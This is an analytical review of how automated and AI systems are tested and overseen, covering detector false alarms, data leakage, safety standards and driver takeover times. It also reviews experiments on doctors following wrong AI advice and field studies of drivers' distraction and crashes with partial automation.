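Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a car's software judges one scene a second, and 1 scene in 100,000 contains a real hazard. The detector catches 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of safe scenes. In 10 million scenes, or about 2,800 hours of driving, it will catch 99 of the 100 hazards and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. An operator could learn to ignore such alarms, but a car that acts on them by itself will brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Passengers would not put up with this for long, and a vehicle behind might hit the car.

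Designers therefore raise the threshold, the level of confidence the software must reach before it treats something as a hazard. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and the hazards caught from 99 to 80. The car now brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours, and 44 per cent of its alarms are real, but it misses 20 hazards instead of one.

The designers have in effect accepted one more missed hazard for every 520 or so needless stops avoided. That may be reasonable if most of the hazards are cardboard boxes but indefensible if they are children. After a crash, an investigator might find that the software had detected the victim with confidence just below the threshold. The threshold would then look reckless, even though a much lower one would have made the car stop too often to be usable.

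A better detector eases the trade-off. A car that brakes only when two sensors agree will catch 98 of the 100 hazards and give about 10 false alarms, if each sensor is as accurate as the original detector and their errors are independent. In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an object that causes an error in one sensor may also cause one in the other.

Tests can also be misleading because hazards are rare. A random sample of scenes would contain too few hazards, so developers often add more. If half the test scenes contain a hazard, 99.9 per cent of the original detector's alarms will be real in the test, compared with 1 per cent on the road. The percentage of alarms that are real means little unless the developer also reports how common hazards were in the test.

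### Why a good test score may not last

Engineers can specify what ordinary software should do and check the program against that specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, explains that for learned software the data set largely replaces the specification. Any gap in the data is therefore also a gap in the specification.

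*Distribution shift* can lower performance without any change in the software. Suppose a detector is right on 99 per cent of daylight scenes and 80 per cent of night scenes. It will score 98 per cent on a test set in which 95 per cent of the scenes show daylight, but it will be right only about 90 per cent of the time in a warehouse that works half its hours at night. Developers who have separate scores for day and night can predict this drop, but not how the detector will perform in conditions missing from the data.

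Tests usually overestimate how well a system will perform in real use, because developers tend to collect the data that is easiest to get. But Kroll and Berzins go too far when they write that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than test estimates, since a test made up of unusually hard cases can underestimate it.

*Shortcut learning* means a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but does not make it right. Suppose every worker in the manufacturer's photographs wears a yellow vest. The software may learn to detect yellow vests instead of people. It will then score well on the test photographs, because they show the same vests, but miss a worker in a dark jacket.

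*Underspecification* means that the training data and the test do not determine which of several different models the developer ends up with. Suppose the manufacturer trains the software twice on the vest photographs, changing only the random numbers that start the process. One version learns body shapes and the other learns vests. Both score 99 per cent, so the manufacturer has no reason to prefer either, but only the first will stop for the person in the dark jacket. Testing both on a few photographs of people without vests would reveal the difference, but the manufacturer would have to think of doing so. Underspecification also makes updates riskier, because retraining could replace the version that learned shapes with one that learned vests without changing the test score.

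*Data leakage* inflates test scores. Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 1,000 patients, and a developer randomly assigns 80 per cent of the scans to training and 20 per cent to testing. About 99.8 per cent of the test scans will come from patients who also have scans in the training data. The model can then do well by recognising patients it has already seen, which will not help with new ones. Assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set prevents this.

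Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage errors in their own fields, and sorted the errors into eight types. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Other researchers tested on events that happened before those in the training data, so the model had information from the future.

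The survey found 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. The researchers' latest count, published in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. One review found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, and another found them in 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

These counts do not show how common leakage is in science generally. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. But the listed fields were included because someone looked for errors and found them, so the proportions could be higher than in fields that nobody has reviewed. Their definition of leakage is also broad enough to include test data from the wrong population, which others would call distribution shift. One of their examples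 is a set of models that detected pneumonia in one hospital's images and did worse on another's, a problem that has recurred in hospital retests of medical software.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the effect of leakage on civil war prediction. Several papers had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better in any of these papers.

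The survey covers scientific papers, not products. A company can often detect leakage by trying a model on a small scale, where an inflated score soon becomes obvious. This works for a program that recommends films, but it is a poor safeguard when errors are rare or slow to appear, as they would be in a program that predicts child maltreatment. Kapoor and Narayanan report that leakage exaggerated performance in that area too.

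### Safety cases and standards

Since no feasible amount of test driving can establish in advance whether a system is safe, engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the pallet vehicle, the main claim might be that it can safely work the night shift. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the software detects people in half-lit aisles and that the brakes stop a loaded vehicle within a metre. Each would need its own trials or analysis.

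A safety case makes assumptions visible. If the detection claim rests on trials in which people wore yellow vests, the manufacturer has to state that everyone in the warehouse will wear one, and a reviewer can then ask about visitors. But a reviewer can question only the assumptions that are written down and the omissions they happen to think of. The manufacturer normally writes the case and has an interest in the outcome. UL 4600, a standard for building and judging safety cases, lists things to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) states in its scope that these lists are incomplete and that the standard's requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

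Standards for learned software in cars are newer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the life cycle of data sets, the validation of AI components, and retraining and renewed approval after release. It does not set a pass mark. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO had already marked the document for revision by February 2026.

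The first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, take a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after release. They must also show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules relied more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass/fail tests.

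US regulators want more fixed tests. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that a manufacturer should know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Fixed tests are easier to enforce, and a manufacturer cannot argue against a failing result. But once the tests are public, developers can tune their software to them, and passing will be weaker evidence of how a vehicle behaves in other situations. A safety case can cover those situations, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it is convincing. Using both would make sense, with fixed tests as a minimum.

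None of this has settled how to show that a learned system is safe. Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Monitoring after release helps because it collects evidence in real conditions, but relying on it exposes the public to the system before the evidence is complete.

The standards are also poorly suited to shared control. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the terms in industry safety standards still carry assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. UL 4600, by contrast, is written for vehicles that nobody supervises. It covers whether the vehicle carries out a change of control properly, but not whether the driver is alert and able to accept control. A manufacturer whose car sometimes hands control back therefore needs separate evidence of how quickly and how well people take over.

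## Experiments on people who oversee automation

Researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and measure how well people cope. Most of these experiments involve drivers who take over from an automated car or doctors who receive advice from a program.

### How long drivers take

In a typical driving experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, sometimes reading or using a phone, while the car drives itself. Then the car sounds a warning or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure the takeover time, which is how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, was 2.72 seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels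 about 82 metres in that time.

Drivers' average times in each condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation between conditions was 1.45 seconds, which does not include differences between drivers in the same condition. Those differences were larger where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver also makes drivers less predictable.

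The table shows how takeover time changed when researchers varied one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 seconds | 6 or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 | 4 or 5 |
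| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 | 6 or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 | 4 or 5 |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 | 6 or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 | 6 or more |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 | 4 or 5 |

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, which explains the first row. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. They advise engineers to give drivers enough time, for example with sensors that detect hazards further ahead, and not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

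Practice makes the overall average look better than it should. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the times come from drivers who had taken over a few minutes earlier. Few everyday users will have had such recent practice. The average also leaves out drivers who never reacted. On the other hand, only five of the experiments used a real car, and people may respond less urgently in a simulator because they know they cannot be hurt.

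The results are also a limited guide to partial automation. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, as many cars with partial automation require. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2 systems. With other differences held constant, their statistical model gives a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at higher levels. But the Level 2 volunteers were in an experiment and had been told to watch the road. A driver who has commuted with the same system for a year may not watch as closely.

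### Why a fast response may not be a good one

Many researchers stop timing a takeover when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before checking a mirror, so the takeover time doesn't show whether the takeover was safe. Suppose two drivers each have seven seconds before they reach a broken-down van. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds and is hit from behind by a lorry has a better takeover time than one who checks the next lane and moves into it after three seconds.

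Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. They also found that warnings indicating the hazard's location did not make drivers respond faster. Such warnings might still help drivers choose the right action, but measuring takeover time would not reveal this.

Earlier reviewers had suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and that ten seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues say that their data cannot support such a rule, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep. If one driver in 1,000 needs more than ten seconds, a fleet that makes a million takeover requests a year will have about 1,000 late takeovers, whatever the average takeover time.

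### Degree of automation

The lumberjack prediction is that people whose machines do more will perform better in routine work and worse after a failure. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it using a meta-analysis they published in 2014 of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

Few of those experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used a rank measure, Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over after a breakdown. In experiments that compared a machine that only supplies information with one that also chooses what to do, the averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. This suggests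 that people's performance when taking over suffers most if the machine had been making the choices for them.

That is useful advice for designers if it holds up, but the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments. Ranks also don't show how much worse people get, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute can produce the same tau.

Almost all the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. According to their table, only one of those four measured how people coped after the automation failed. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to how well they coped. The meta-analysis therefore contains very little evidence about how trained professionals recover from automation failures.

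In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tried to fill this gap with a nuclear simulator test. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The predicted harm did not appear, and the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues object to the valve fault, the small number of crews and the test of awareness. The test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems also moved in the predicted direction. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

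These criticisms are fair, but they only weaken the contrary result and provide no evidence from professionals for the prediction. The prediction has decent support from studies of students doing simplified tasks. Nobody has shown whether it holds for trained crews in complex plants, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can study automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known example, an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated images with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of images correctly. When it was wrong, this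 fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and about 46 per cent for the most experienced. The radiologists did not rate the same images without suggestions, so some of the drop could be due to harder images.

A smaller experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the least experienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from being misled by AI, and the mammogram experiment suggests that it does not.

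More recent trials use large language models, which can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

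If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. But every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether doctors with the faulty version did worse than they would have without ChatGPT. It also cannot show that the course was useless, because no untrained doctors took part.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors switched to the right answer in 64.3 per cent of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, but they gave up a right answer in 35.4 per cent of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

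Doctors were more likely to accept advice that had a supporting citation, whether the advice was correct or wrong. They accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time with a citation and 34 per cent without one. They resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time with a citation, compared with 92 per cent without one. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap.

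### Agreeing with a wrong machine

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a program may have reached it independently, so counting shared errors can overstate how much doctors rely on the program. In the pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's error. The pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of the 93 and right in the other 12.

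Those 12 are still a substantial share of the cases where harm was possible. At most 39 of the pathologists' unassisted diagnoses can have been right once the 81 are excluded. At least 31 per cent of those correct diagnoses therefore became wrong, close to the third of correct answers that doctors abandoned in favour of the language model's.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice makes a difference. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

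- **A diagnosis only:** accuracy was 5 points higher than for radiologists working alone, which could have been chance.
- **A list of five possible diagnoses:** accuracy was 2.5 points higher, which could also have been chance.
- **A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning:** accuracy was 12.2 points higher, a clear improvement.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses gave its first answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figure was about 30 per cent for those who saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw only a diagnosis. Seeing alternatives seems to have made radiologists less likely to doubt the first answer, although it might be expected to encourage doubt.

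The 12.2-point gain with step-by-step reasoning may be partly due to more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for reasoning when they looked only at cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but this excluded many of the cases where AI made the most difference.

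### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

The doctors in most of these trials did better with AI than without it. A harder test is whether a person and a program together beat whichever of them is better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the program, but to do worse than the program alone when it was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text.

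The earlier example of a doctor who is right on 90 per cent of scans and a program that is right on 95 per cent shows why this happens. If their errors are independent, both are right on 85.5 scans in 100 and they disagree on 14. To beat the program, the doctor must choose correctly in more than 9.5 of the 14 disagreements, or about 68 per cent. A doctor who chooses correctly 64 per cent of the time, roughly as in the language model experiment, will be right on about 94.5 scans in 100, which is much better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the program alone.

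Recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. Sánchez reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed AI alone.

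These trials show that adding a person to a more accurate program does not necessarily make its decisions more accurate. They do not show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the program received a complete written case that somebody had already prepared. In a clinic, a doctor has to examine the patient and decide what to ask.

### Remedies

Some remedies make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a program that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. But participants least liked the designs that worked best, and a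 busy hospital might soon switch them off.

Another approach is to make people answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of this kind. It matters what people have to justify, because someone who answers only for speed has little reason to check the automation.

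Explanations from the machine do not reliably help people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations often contained errors.

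*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the most direct test of a remedy in medicine. Seventy-two doctors with AI training each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

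This is encouraging, but the coloured light gave doctors new information about which answers were likely to be wrong, not just a reminder to be careful. It will help less if all the models make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors even less likely to check. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so it does not show which of them helped.

### How often machines fail in the laboratory

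Researchers make the automation fail often so that they have enough failures to measure. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial, 30 per cent in the mammogram experiment and 20 to 35 per cent in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. In the pathology trial, where the researchers did not plant errors, the advice was wrong in 2.3 per cent of observations.

A high rate of wrong advice in an experiment exaggerates the harm to average accuracy. Suppose wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy by 28 points on each case it affects, as the Pakistani trial suggests. Average accuracy then falls by 14 points if half the advice is wrong, but by only about 0.6 points if 2.3 per cent is wrong. Correct advice in the other cases may more than make up for that smaller loss.

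Participants in a laboratory trial who notice several bad suggestions in an hour will probably start checking, while a doctor who has not seen one for months may stop. Such trials can show that people follow wrong advice, but are a poor guide to how often they will do so after a year of use. In a hospital that makes 100,000 diagnoses a year, an error rate of 2.3 per cent would mean 2,300 wrong suggestions. If doctors' accuracy on those cases fell by 28 percentage points, they would make about 640 more wrong diagnoses. If they always followed the program, the number could be as high as 2,300.

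Hazards are also too common in many experiments. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how high prevalence and AI affect radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In the Swedish MASAI screening trial, which Sánchez reviews, standard reading found cancer in about 5 women in 1,000. Cancer was therefore about 100 times as common in the experiment, and expecting it that often changes the reader's task.

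MASAI avoids this problem because it took place in a real screening programme, with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent less reading work. The rate of cancers discovered between screening rounds was no worse. This is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together on a well-defined task. However, the trial compared two whole ways of working, so it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

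### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

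In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that laws like this rest on a false assumption, because people mostly cannot do what the laws expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility to the person who uses it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews the decision.

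The experiments support much of this criticism. Doctors who had studied how to evaluate AI output still followed wrong advice, so awareness of the problem is a weak safeguard.

Defenders of oversight reply that bad results often come from poorly arranged oversight. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, the warehouse supervisor failed because the job lacked some of these conditions. The coloured-lights trial also supports the defenders, since doctors with better information made better decisions about the same advice.

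Green's claim is too strong if it means that people cannot usefully oversee machines. The doctors who kept about two-thirds of their correct answers prevented errors. But a law that relies on a person to catch errors needs to account for how many will get through, and Article 14 does not set a number. The strongest part of Green's proposal is that it requires evidence in advance, which defenders of oversight could also accept. A hospital could insert known errors into a trial run and count how many its own doctors catch at their normal pace and workload. The errors would have to be rare to be realistic, so the trial would take much longer than an afternoon with six written cases.

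## Studies of people using automation in everyday work and driving

Outside the laboratory, people have months to get used to a machine and choose when to switch it on. Researchers study this use with cameras in cars, or with existing insurance claims, hospital records and software logs. The evidence is realistic because users make their own choices, but those choices also make causes hard to establish. The people who use automation, and the situations in which they use it, may differ from those without it.

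### Distraction in cars that steer themselves

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has worked with MIT's AgeLab to study drivers in cars fitted with cameras. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed 29 Boston-area drivers who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires a hand on the wheel. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and noted when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

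Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time that each group spent on these distractions.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, original software) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers, after the first update) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
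| C (9 drivers, after both updates) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Reagan and colleagues think these drivers needed time to develop trust. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The later figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes of distraction, and one driver eating a long breakfast could account for much of that. Group C used the system for about 26 hours in total, but it differed from the other groups in other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways, and the training stressed the benefits of the system, while the training for the first two groups had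 stressed its limits.

While Pilot Assist was on, the time group A spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent. In group B it fell to zero, and the increase in distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming.

Drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist, which makes any comparison with manual driving uncertain. A driver who waits for an empty road before eating may also wait for one before switching on the automation. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that hands-free driving and glances down or at the central screen increased immediately after drivers switched on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Attention that declines during uneventful monitoring would do so more slowly, so these owners either treated the system as permission to look away or switched it on because they already wanted to.

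More recent AgeLab work supports the idea that the switch is part of a larger change. In *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, Wu (2026) describes Zhao and Gershon's analysis of when drivers hand over control or take it back. Drivers' behaviour, the car's motion and the driving context all changed measurably several seconds before the switch. Comparing the moments before and after a switch therefore does not isolate the effect of automation, even with the same driver on the same road.

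### How drivers adapt to warnings

Cars with partial automation usually warn drivers who seem inattentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people who had never used such systems responded to the warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver applied a turning force to the steering wheel. If the driver did not, the car displayed a message and a flashing blue light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

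The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, warnings that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated.

In video of the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks, but in week 4 they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the warning stopped.

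The system also supervised drivers unreliably because its sensor measured steering force as a proxy for attention. In about half of the first-stage warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers could also satisfy the sensor without paying attention, and 126 times they stopped a warning with a knee or another part of the body.

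The first warning drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 per cent in the ten seconds before the warning to 56 per cent during it, mostly because they looked at the screen where the message appeared.

Drivers were locked out of Autopilot 16 times, more often than the researchers had expected. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after being locked out. Only one lockout happened in the last week, which suggests that the penalty worked, but this pattern depends so heavily on one driver that it may not hold for others.

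A simulator study lasting one afternoon could not have revealed this adaptation. But every driver received the warnings, so the study does not show how attention would have changed without them. The drivers were also getting used to a new car, which may have affected their attention. The researchers examined only the seconds around warnings, so the findings do not show that attention fell over whole journeys. In about a third of the first-stage cases, they had no usable record of where the driver was looking.

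IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) concludes that cars need stronger safeguards. One candidate is a driver monitoring system that tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, but drivers can adapt to that too. In MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Gershon describes "check behaviors", such as glancing at the road just long enough to prevent an alert. NTSB chair Homendy cited the Tesla study in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, when the board met to discuss two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode.

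### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

More distraction does not necessarily lead to more crashes, because the car may compensate for the driver's inattention, or drivers may look away only when the road is easy. Studies should measure crash rates and compare cars that have driving automation with cars that have automatic emergency braking but not driving automation, since new cars often have both.

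The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for the same models with and without various features. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same features had 13 per cent fewer such claims, or 25 per cent fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Adding partial automation again made no significant difference.

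Even the gain from BMW's adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because BMWs with it also had a better emergency brake, which used a camera as well as radar (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). Claims data also do not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was using. Many claims come from minor low-speed crashes, where partial automation would rarely be in use, so the data could hide a benefit on motorways.

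Cicchino therefore used police records from 17 US states and counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent. On motorways, Rogues with partial automation ran into the back of other vehicles 26 per cent less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone. They also drifted out of their lane and crashed 25 per cent less often than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

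Cicchino repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. The equipped cars still had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes and 31 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes. If the automation had been preventing the crashes, this advantage should have largely disappeared on those roads, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

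Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Headlights are less likely to explain the difference in rear-end crashes, because the car in front has its own lights. Another possible explanation is that people who pay for optional driver assistance drive more carefully.

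The check on slower roads is clever, but Cicchino acknowledges a weakness. She knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on each type of road. Suppose owners with partial automation do 60 per cent of their driving on motorways and other owners do 40 per cent. If everyone drives equally safely, the equipped cars will appear to have a third fewer crashes on other roads, because they are driven there less. They will also appear to have 50 per cent more crashes on motorways, which could hide a real benefit.

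For BMWs, lane-departure crashes on motorways were 11 per cent less frequent with partial automation than with lane-departure prevention alone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 32 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. This interval is too wide to rule out either a useful benefit or a modest harm. Limited use makes any effect harder to detect. If a system cuts crashes by 20 per cent while it is on, and owners have it on for 40 per cent of their miles, their crash rate falls by only 8 per cent.

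The possible benefit is also small. Cicchino calculates that 6 per cent of crashes reported to US police in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half their miles on those roads, it could prevent at most 3 per cent of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

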